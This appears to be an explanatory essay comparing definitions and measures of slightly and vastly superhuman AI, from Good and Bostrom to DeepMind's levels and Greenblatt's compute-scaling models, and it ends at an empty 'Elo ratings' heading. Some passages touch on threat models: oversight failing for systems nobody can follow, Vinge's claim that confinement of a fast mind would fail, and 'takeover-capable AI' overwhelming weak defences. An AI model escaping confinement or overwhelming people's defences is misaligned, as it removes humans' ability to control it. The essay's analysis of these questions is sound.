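# How far above human level: slightly and vastly superhuman AI, and why the difference matters

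## What lies above human level

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that does cognitive work better than people do. It ranges from a system somewhat better than the best scientist or programmer to one that could outthink all of humanity working together. Company heads, researchers and governments use "superintelligence" for systems anywhere in this range, often without saying which they mean.

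Two forecasts from early 2026 both pass for predictions of superintelligence but describe very different levels of ability. In February, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence would at some stage run a major company better than any executive could, including Altman, and that early versions were perhaps a couple of years away (Angelo, 2026). Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, told Fortune (2026) readers to expect AI to "exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030. Musk had given an earlier date for a lower bar. *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Musk told the Davos meeting in January that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest. Comparing only the 2030 date with Altman's makes Musk's timeline look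 about two years slower, although Musk expects AI to surpass the best individual sooner than Altman does.

The word "superintelligence" has since gained a looser use that doesn't refer to any particular level of ability. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the US government would call AI in general "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* reports.

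How far an AI is above human level affects how soon it is likely to arrive, whether people can oversee it, and how dangerous it is. A forecast of when AI will outperform the best scientist is little help in predicting when it will outperform all scientists working together. Experts with enough time can probably check much of the work of a system slightly better than they are, but far less of the work of one whose methods nobody can follow. An AI that outperforms only individuals is less dangerous because large organisations could still resist it.

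Altman now explicitly links control of AI to its level of intelligence. At the end of November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week later, Altman said on a podcast that governments would need to cap AI's intelligence relative to people, because "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Applying such a cap would require specifying how far above people AI may go, and which people it is compared with.

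### AGI, superintelligence and effective compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term this way. Other writers set the bar higher, some at the level of the best human experts.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that is better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word much of its present meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, he did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks,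 such as holding a conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines it more vaguely as a mind far ahead of human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". That definition doesn't specify which humans the mind must surpass. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large groups of experts, which is a much harder test than comparing it with any one person.

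Any definition of superhuman AI therefore depends largely on the comparison group, meaning the humans against whom we measure a system. A slightly superhuman AI is better than the best individual people at most cognitive tasks, but a large, well-run group of experts could still do anything it can. A vastly superhuman AI outperforms any group of people on virtually all cognitive tasks, no matter how large the group is or how long its members work.

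Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets from one chip what used to take three, a company that adopts the method has in effect tripled its stock of chips without buying any. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three rates. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient:

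1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round the yearly growth in effective compute down to a factor of 10. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI instance that companies can run today, they could then run more instances than there are people on Earth. The contribution from better algorithms is uncertain, and the paper also cites an estimate of 6 for recent models, which would raise the total growth factor to 22.5 a year.

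These figures describe the inputs to AI rather than its ability. If each further gain in ability of a given size takes ten times the compute of the one before, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces one such gain a year, and progress is steady. If ability instead rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues regard both outcomes as possible, along with anything in between, so even enormous amounts of compute might not produce vastly superhuman AI.

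### Two pictures of the scale

How long AI stays near human level as it improves depends partly on how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that this range is very narrow. In everyday life, people use a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky redraws it with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, the last two almost touching, and the line extending far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot share the same basic brain design, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with only small differences between them, and that a chimp could not tell the two apart.

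On this picture, an AI that improves steadily would seem dim for a long time, then cross the human range quickly and pass Einstein without slowing. The slightly superhuman stage would be short. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. If Hofstadter is correct, AI could stay within the range of human experts for a long time before surpassing them.

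Yudkowsky assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, and that minds with similar designs have similar amounts of it. The second assumption is weaker. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* pointed out that a mouse has the same brain parts as a human, so the same reasoning would put the mouse next to Einstein. Small differences in design can evidently make large differences in what a mind achieves, and anyone asking what an AI will do is asking about achievement. Yudkowsky also puts planet-sized computers from science fiction at the far right of his line of intelligence, and admits that this is generalising from fiction. The same essay gives a better argument that the line continues past humans. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and physics is a late and awkward use of it. A brain that needs its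 full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers is unlikely to be near any limit.

Tim Urban, on the blog Wait But Why (2015), pictures intelligence as a staircase on which each kind of animal has a step. A machine two steps above humans would be "only slightly superintelligent", yet as far above us as we are above chimps. A chimp can get used to a skyscraper but cannot grasp that people built it, and in Urban's view we would be just as unable to understand what the machine made, even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top of the staircase would be as far above us as we are above ants. Urban also expects the climb to speed up, with a step taking years near the bottom but hours once the machine is two steps above us.

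This assumes that every step up is a change of kind, so that those below cannot understand those above. The only clear example is the step from chimp to human, and the same may not hold for the steps above us. People have language, writing and mathematics, and can often check an answer that they could never have found. How far that ability extends is an open question, but Urban's conclusion that nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would do requires that it not extend to superintelligence at all. Urban also uses "slightly" for a machine whose work no group of people could do or even comprehend, which is vastly superhuman by the definition above. A reader who applies Urban's sense of the word to an AI that is a little better than the best programmer will badly overrate that AI.

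### Faster, more numerous or better

Both pictures show ability increasing along a single scale, but Bostrom's 2014 book separates three ways of exceeding humans. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, compares them to a baker getting better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Urban imagines a machine that thinks like a person but a million times faster, so that it gets through a decade of thought in about five minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. One example would be a software company staffed by a million copies of one good programmer, each working on its own part of the product. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third kind, a quality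 superintelligence, as at least as fast as a human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual example is again the chimp. Urban writes that even with its brain sped up thousands of times and ten years to try, a chimp could not work out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a person can do in a few hours.

These advantages are good for different jobs. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when a job splits into parts, and even then they have to communicate. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments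 get done first, and that each of their own had been much harder than the last. These are recollections and rough counts, but on either account a thousand times as many minds does not mean a thousand times as many discoveries.

Bostrom adds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they can all reach the same capabilities. In the short run, the distinction matters a great deal when placing a system on the scale. A single copy of an AI may be slightly superhuman, while a million fast copies working together may be well beyond any research institute. Genewein and colleagues therefore count such a collective as one system.

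### What computing power adds

Software has several advantages over brains simply because it is software. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What it means today or in principle | What more computing power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model takes in several books in seconds | Wider channels to data, sensors and machines |
| Processing speed | Engineers can speed up an AI's reasoning, or run many lines of it in parallel | Quicker or broader reasoning, though with diminishing returns |
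| Memory | Models memorise large parts of the internet | A larger working memory with faster access |
| Moving between machines | The same AI runs on any sufficiently powerful computer | Upgrades to better hardware, possibly in mid-run |
| Exact copying | A copy has the original's code and all its accumulated experience | More copies, which operators can pause, restore or start on demand |
| Shared learning | Copies can pool what each of them has learned | More experience to pool, at higher bandwidth |

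Copying and shared learning have no real human counterpart. A hospital that needs a thousand more specialists has to train a thousand people, each from the beginning, and what one learns on the ward reaches the others slowly, through talk and papers. A company could train one AI specialist, start a thousand copies, and share each copy's experience with all the others. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of what another agent saw and did is sometimes not enough to learn good decisions from. Identical copies can partly get around this because they can exchange the raw corrections that training makes to a model as well as the records.

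As computing costs fall, very large numbers of copies could cheaply do what the best models can now do at great expense, even if no better model ever appeared. If the computing cost of a fixed task drops fourfold a year, a rate Genewein and colleagues think is conservative, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

People also gain from faster computers, but less, because a computer speeds up only the work they hand to it. Brains, however, may be more energy-efficient than digital chips. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that the advantage in the table's first row may be partly a handicap. Humans take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form deep, compressed models of the world and of each other. A machine that exchanges information much faster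 might never need such abstractions, and so might never develop them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

Most of the table concerns speed and quantity. It covers better thinking only indirectly, through longer reasoning and larger training runs, where uncertainty about how much ability extra compute adds matters most. So the case that AI will surpass people in speed and quantity is stronger than the case that it will soon have thoughts no human could follow.

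### Jagged ability

AI systems do not improve evenly across tasks. A system is jagged if it is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, described a "Jagged Frontier" in the days of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In *Superhuman?*, published in One Useful Thing, he noted that GPT-4 produced better start-up ideas than trained business students and could give good medical diagnoses, but might get simple arithmetic wrong when writing a prescription.

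By December 2026, AI's peak abilities are far higher. OpenAI has used AI to construct a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. An OpenAI system working on its own found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs. Each flaw would let an ordinary user gain wider control of a machine. Genewein and colleagues list both results but judge that current models, though already superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough to count as AGI, which requires only matching a median person on most cognitive tasks.

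So AI will not reach human level at everything at the same moment. As Genewein and colleagues point out, the first system to match a typical person at everything will already be superhuman at many things. A single line or staircase hides this because it gives each system one position, when a jagged system has many. Which position matters depends on the question. To break into computers on a large scale, an AI needs to be far better than people at finding software flaws, but not at much else. To replace a research laboratory, it has to be good at every step of the work, since the step it does worst will hold up the rest.

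## Naming the level that is meant

A jagged system performs at different levels on different tasks, so whether someone calls it superintelligent depends on their definition. Researchers have published more than a dozen definitions of levels at or above the best human ability. They differ in which people they compare the AI with, how many tasks they cover and how big a lead they require.

### Early definitions

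The oldest definition still in regular use comes from the statistician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good doesn't quantify "far", but the bar is high because the machine has to beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". That argument requires much less than the definition does, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the process.

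In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, which involves more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, and thought that most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind.

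The word "weakly" in "weakly superhuman" is misleading. Vinge's own example is a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, which he uses to argue that confining it would fail. In about ten weeks, such a mind would do 200,000 years of thinking, as much as 20,000 people do in ten years. It might achieve less with that time than 20,000 different people would, but it would still be much more than slightly superhuman.

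The philosopher David Chalmers again ranked AI by its level of intelligence in *The Singularity* (2010). In his scheme, AI has human-level intelligence, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The labels help separate the steps of an argument, because someone can accept that AI will lead to AI+ and still doubt that AI+ will lead to AI++. But they treat intelligence as a single quantity, and the mouse comparison suggests a large gap without giving a unit to measure it. Bostrom's 2014 definition omits the mouse comparison but still requires breadth, describing superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest.

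### Percentiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" replaced these impressions with percentiles. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how broad its abilities are. There are five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
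- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso): at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than 100% of humans

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for an AI's written English is fluent, literate adults. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman Narrow AI. A general system at the Superhuman level is artificial superintelligence.

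A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most tasks, though it may be well above or below it on the rest. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots as Emerging AGI overall but Competent at short essays and simple code. They recommend that developers publish the full mix of levels. Their scale is the best published one for describing a product, because anyone using it has to say both how good the system is and how broad.

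The framework is also unfinished. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or give a figure for "most", except that it will probably be a very high percentage short of 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, finds that the framework treats breadth explicitly but needs to specify further how percentiles relate to levels. Breadth has only two values, narrow and general, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), offers five grades of generality instead. An agent reaches one of these grades by working across domains that require different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.

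For anyone interested in how far above humans an AI is, a worse problem is that percentiles stop at 100. A system that slightly outperformed the best mathematician and one that did in a second what the whole profession couldn't do in a century would both outperform 100% of humans. Both would be at the top level, so the definition no longer includes Good's requirement that the machine "far" surpass humans.

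### Contests with people

Writers on AI alignment also use a scale that compares an AI with particular people in one domain at a time. In chess, a par-human system wins some games and loses some, as a program on a home computer did against a strong amateur in 1991. A high-human system performs as well as exceptionally good players, as the best programs did just before 1996. A superhuman system always wins, as programs did by 2006.

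Two further levels describe whether a system's performance can still be improved. A system is efficient when human advice no longer improves its performance. Chess programs reached roughly that point around 2016, when teams of a person and a computer began losing to computers alone. A system is optimal when no better performance is possible, which has been true of the best checkers programs since 2007.

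AI systems don't always reach these levels in the same order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an optimal program at that game isn't superhuman. A program that beats everyone is superhuman, but it isn't efficient if it still makes the occasional move that a master can see is wrong. The distinction between superhuman and efficient is the most useful one on any of the scales for deciding whether to keep people involved in a task, because a human reviewer can improve a superhuman system's results until it becomes efficient. The scale works less well for tasks with no agreed way to score performance, such as foreign policy, where it is hard to say what always winning would mean.

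### Standard deviations

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines two milestones for AI research and two for cognitive work in general.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research. It has to do all of a company's coding and match the company's top researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This is close to the machine that Good's argument depends on. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is ahead of the top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher is ahead of the median one. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Across the same range of work, an ASI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead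 of the median professional.

"Twice the lead" has an exact meaning. Imagine drawing an endless supply of researchers from the process that produced the company's real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and let p be the share of them whom the AI outperforms. The AI Futures Project converts p into a number of standard deviations above the median, s, using the inverse of the normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

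s = Φ⁻¹(p)

A SIAR is then an AI for which

s(SIAR) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)]

The median human is at zero, so a SIAR is three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the SIAR is at 9. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 reaches 3, and about one in nine billion billion reaches 9. Nobody has observed a researcher at that level, and real ability may not follow a bell curve that far out. The formula sets a bar above the human maximum, which percentiles cannot do, but it gives little idea of what an AI at that bar could achieve.

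The general milestones also have a practical test, in which the AI is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. An ASI could do so at the higher standard. The "median professional" here is the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Without that adjustment, the bar would vary between professions with the number and ability of the people who enter them.

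These milestones suit forecasting because each marks a point at which the pace of progress might change. But they all compare the AI with individuals, so the definition leaves open whether an AI at 9 standard deviations could outdo a whole research institute.

### Groups of people

An AI can beat every individual and still lose to a team. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show this with a small model economy in which work requires both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which a low score in either one drags down:

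coder alone: 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

coder and writer together, averaging 5 and 5: 2 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5) = 5

By the same formula, an AI with a skill of 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4, which is more than twice that of anyone working alone but less than that of a pair of specialists. Imas and colleagues therefore treat coordination as a separate ability. Their supercompetent AI exceeds every human at every task but coordinates too poorly for teams of it to grow without limit. Their supercooperative AI coordinates well enough that a bigger team always produces more per member, but it doesn't beat the best human at every task. Their ASI meets both conditions and also coordinates better than any human.

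Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* defines ASI by comparison with the largest organisations. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in about a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. A group with unlimited tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no AI would ever count as better than people.

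Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system that performs virtually the same with or without the help of a large group of humans. This is the efficient level from the chess scale, extended to everything. They rejected this definition partly because it would be harder to meet and partly because it could be taken to mean that people would be obsolete. An ASI that needed no help with its thinking might still need people to use it for something they found worthwhile.

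Others define superintelligence by comparison with real human groups rather than ideal ones. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes superhuman from superintelligent AI. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though perhaps only mildly, and top humans may still do better at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain. Some writers on AI risk similarly distinguish "moderate" from "overwhelming" superintelligence. An overwhelming superintelligence is so much smarter than humanity that people would have to change fundamentally, for instance by enhancing their own intelligence, to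 have any chance of competing with it.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) requires a system at its top level, AAI-5, to beat teams of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks in a test battery. Such a margin is too consistent to attribute to luck, but it can be tiny if there are enough tests.

### The scales side by side

| Level | Compared with | Tasks | Size of lead |
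|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far", with no figure |
| Vinge: weak superhumanity | A human mind | Whatever a human mind can do | Speed only, possibly a millionfold |
| Vinge: strong superhumanity | A human mind at any speed | Not stated | A difference in kind, as between dog and human |
| Chalmers: AI+ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence overall | Any |
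| Chalmers: AI++ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence overall | As large as that human's lead over a mouse |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | Humans, without saying which | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly", with no figure |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent, Expert and Exceptional AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | Most cognitive tasks | 50th, 90th and 99th percentile |
| Morris and colleagues: ASI | Every individual human | Most cognitive tasks | Any |
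| Alignment scale: par-human | A chosen human opponent | One domain | None; wins some, loses some |
| Alignment scale: high-human | Exceptionally good people | One domain | None; about equal |
| Alignment scale: superhuman | Human opponents | One domain | Enough to win always |
| Alignment scale: efficient | The same AI with human advice | One domain | Advice adds nothing |
| Alignment scale: optimal | The best possible performance | One domain | No room for improvement |
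| AI Futures Project: SAR | The top researcher at an AI company | AI research | At least equal |
| AI Futures Project: SIAR | The top researcher at an AI company | AI research | Twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least equal |
| AI Futures Project: ASI | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice their lead over the median professional |
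| Imas and colleagues: ASI | Every individual human | Every task, plus coordination | Any, but teams must gain from growing |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: superhuman AI | The smartest individuals | A wide range of hard tasks, with a few exceptions | Clear, but possibly mild |
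| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: superintelligent AI | Individuals and real-world groups | Every practically important domain | People cannot compete |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Humanity as a whole | Not stated; outthinking humanity strategically | Humanity would have to change fundamentally to compete |
| Chojecki: AAI-5 | Teams of experts | Every family of tasks in a test battery | Statistically significant |

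Four rows of the table define the term ASI. The least demanding definition requires a system to outperform individual humans by any margin on most tasks, while the most demanding describes a system that could replace an entire research field.

### A mathematician that cannot run a business

An AI could beat every living mathematician at mathematics but fail whenever someone gives it a business to run. Current AI partly resembles this. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that an OpenAI system had used a machine-checked proof to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson reported that another AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues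 mention AI's work on both problems but still do not count current AI as AGI.

The description leaves out how good the system is at everything else, and most of the verdicts depend on that. The table below gives two versions.

| Scale | Typical human ability at everything else | Slightly better than the best people at everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Not ultraintelligent | Not ultraintelligent |
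| Chalmers | Probably AI | Probably AI+ |
| Bostrom | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent, because the lead is small |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman Narrow AI at mathematics, Emerging AGI overall | ASI |
| Alignment scale | Superhuman at mathematics, below human level at business | Superhuman in most domains, below human level at business |
| AI Futures Project | None of the four milestones | SAR, and perhaps TED-AI |
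| Imas and colleagues | Not supercompetent | Not supercompetent |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | Between AGI and ASI |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Neither level | Superhuman, not superintelligent |
| Chojecki | Below AAI-5 | Below AAI-5 |

The broader version of the system is a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition, which requires superhuman performance only on most tasks and by any margin. It falls far short of Good's definition, because it fails at one intellectual activity and doesn't far surpass anyone at the others. Whether it is a TED-AI could depend on employment statistics, because it fails the practical test if more than 5% of American remote jobs consist of running businesses.

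Under the narrower version, two scales from the same company don't match. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI, which has median human ability, with what Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues take the median only among people who have the relevant skill. A typical adult cannot program or read a contract properly, so an AI with typical ability at everything falls well below the median programmer or lawyer. It therefore counts as AGI under Genewein's definition but only as Emerging under Morris's.

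The table has no row for Vinge's categories because the description doesn't specify how the system wins. Its advantage is weak in Vinge's sense if it does ordinary mathematics extremely fast, and strong, at least in mathematics, if it has ideas that no human mathematician would reach in any amount of time.

More mathematical skill would do little to improve the system's prospects in business. If mathematics and business replace coding and writing in the model of Imas and colleagues, an AI rated 10 for mathematics and 1 for business has a competence of about 1.8, the same as a lone human specialist. Raising its mathematics rating to 1,000 increases its competence only to about 2. A forecast that such a system will transform the economy therefore needs a further premise, such as that people will be willing to run the business for it.

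### How the word came to cover less

Good and Bostrom both required a large lead over humans. Morris and colleagues require a lead for ASI, but it can be of any size. Genewein and colleagues set a high bar themselves, but accept that an AI merely at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably, separating them only where its story involves an AI that starts out weakly superhuman. People now also loosely call a model superintelligent when it is better than most humans at some specific tasks, a standard that the chess computer Deep Blue and a pocket calculator both meet.

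People who write about AI risk disagree about whether to resist this weaker use of "superintelligence." The word's history supports those who want to keep the old meaning, and so does its ordinary sense, since nobody pictures Superman as slightly stronger than the strongest man. They see the weaker usage as marketing, and don't think people trying to reason carefully should give up a word whenever advertisers adopt it. And if companies sell "superintelligence" every year and nothing terrible happens, warnings about superintelligence in the old sense will seem to have been proved wrong.

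Those who prefer a new term reply that the weaker systems are the ones most people now build and study, and that these people need a word for them and will keep using "superintelligence" regardless of objections. Specialists who insist on the old meaning will constantly have to correct people. On this view, it is better to give the extreme case a clumsy name that no advertiser would want, such as "overwhelming superintelligence".

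The main objection to "overwhelming" is that whether an AI overwhelms people depends partly on the people. The same AI that could defeat a badly defended society might fail against one with secure computers and close monitoring. An AI might also win through speed, numbers or surprise without being smarter than humanity. Critics have suggested calling systems that are dangerous in this sense "takeover-capable AI" and keeping "superintelligence" to describe intelligence. Supporters of "overwhelming" answer that they want to prevent people from being overwhelmed, and that strengthening society's defences is one way to do so.

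The critics are right about scales of ability. An AI's level on such a scale should describe the AI alone, so it should not change when a government improves its computer security. Someone assessing a threat does need to compare the AI with the defences, but should then describe both.

Neither side can expect its preferred word to keep its meaning. The meaning of "AGI" has already shifted too. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI and superintelligence, reserves "full AGI" for a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. That is nearer to a TED-AI than to the median-level AGI of Genewein and colleagues. A new term's meaning could shift just as easily, so a writer who needs readers to know which level is meant has to describe that level.

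### What a claim has to state

Any claim that an AI is or will be superhuman has to state whom the AI surpasses, on which tasks, and by how much.

A claim that an AI is superhuman needs to specify what tools the people in the comparison have. Morris and colleagues point out that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids. Likewise, an AI that beats unaided lawyers may not beat lawyers who use last year's AI. The claim also needs a rule for which tasks can be exceptions, because an AI could outperform people at "virtually all" tasks and still fail at running businesses. Finally, it needs a unit for the AI's lead, such as time saved, standard deviations or the number of people it would take to match the AI.

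By this test, Altman's forecast of an AI that runs a major company better than any executive is two-thirds complete, because it names the people and the task but not the margin. It also leaves open whether the same AI could do mathematics. Musk's forecast of AI that exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined names no tasks, and its comparison group is ambiguous. The group could be eight billion people as they are now, mostly working on unrelated things and often against each other, or the best organisation that anyone could recruit from among them. The first is much easier to surpass, and an AI could do so years before it surpassed the second.

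## Measuring how far above humans a system is

Most familiar measures of ability compare people with other people. A percentile, an IQ or an exam grade can distinguish a good lawyer from a very good one, but it can't show how far a better system is above the best lawyer alive. A few measures, such as chess ratings, extend past the human range, but each covers only part of what people mean by "smarter".

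### Rank and standard deviations

Percentiles stop at 100, and ranks stop at 1. Near the top, a rank is easier to picture than a percentile. In a profession of two million people, the 99.9th percentile is about rank 2,000.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control powerful AI, described two ways past that limit in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025). One extends rank by imagining ten Earths, each with its own two million members of the profession, and comparing the AI with the best person from all of them. An AI as good as that person is ahead of our best by about as much as our best is ahead of our tenth best. Larger leads can be described the same way by imagining more Earths.

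The other extends standard deviations, on the assumption that ability within a profession follows a bell curve. For a profession of two million, the positions are roughly these:

| Standard deviations above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rank 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Rank 300,000 |
| 2 | Rank 50,000 |
| 3 | Rank 2,700 |
| 4 | Rank 63 |
| 5 | Best person from 2 Earths |
| 6 | Best person from 500 Earths |
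| 7 | Best person from 400,000 Earths |

The steps get steeper. Going from 1 to 2 standard deviations cuts the number of people ahead by a factor of about 7. From 4 to 5 the factor is about 110, and from 6 to 7 about 770. In the rank model each step of progress cuts the number by the same factor every time. If x is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute and a is a constant, the share of people still ahead falls like this:

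rank model: 10^(−ax)

standard-deviation model: roughly 10^(−(ax)²)

Squaring makes little difference while x is small and an enormous one later. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold or, on the other model, adds 1.2 standard deviations. In both cases part of the compute also goes into running three times as many copies, each a quarter faster. Starting from an AI about as good as the best person in the profession, the two guesses lead to very different places:

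| Tenfold increases in effective compute | Rank model: best person from | Standard-deviation model | The same, in Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 Earth | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 Earths | 6.2 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 400 Earths | 7.4 | 7 million |
| 3 | 8,000 Earths | 8.6 | 125 billion |

The models started at nearly the same point, but after a thousandfold increase in effective compute, they differ by a factor of about 16 million in the number of Earths.

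Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall but expects the rank model to be more accurate around the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken longer to cross that range than the bell curve implies. Beyond that range, the progress the rank model predicts seems too slow. Greenblatt gives the example of the board game Go, where the best program anyone could build now might be three to eight tenfold steps past the point where programs first beat the best human. At three steps, the rank model implies that the program would be only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, but Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

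The Earths are only a loose illustration. Human variation probably runs out at 7 to 9 standard deviations, because the brain has to fit in a skull, and beyond that point no number of Earths would produce the person required. A figure of 11 standard deviations extrapolates whatever makes some people better than others beyond what any person could be.

The number of standard deviations gained from each tenfold increase in compute is also very uncertain. To estimate it, Greenblatt compared the exam results of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with those of GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The gain was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school entrance exam and 1.9 on a calculus exam. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggests a much larger gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Even a correct figure would not show how much the extra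 ability is worth, which varies between fields.

### Elo ratings

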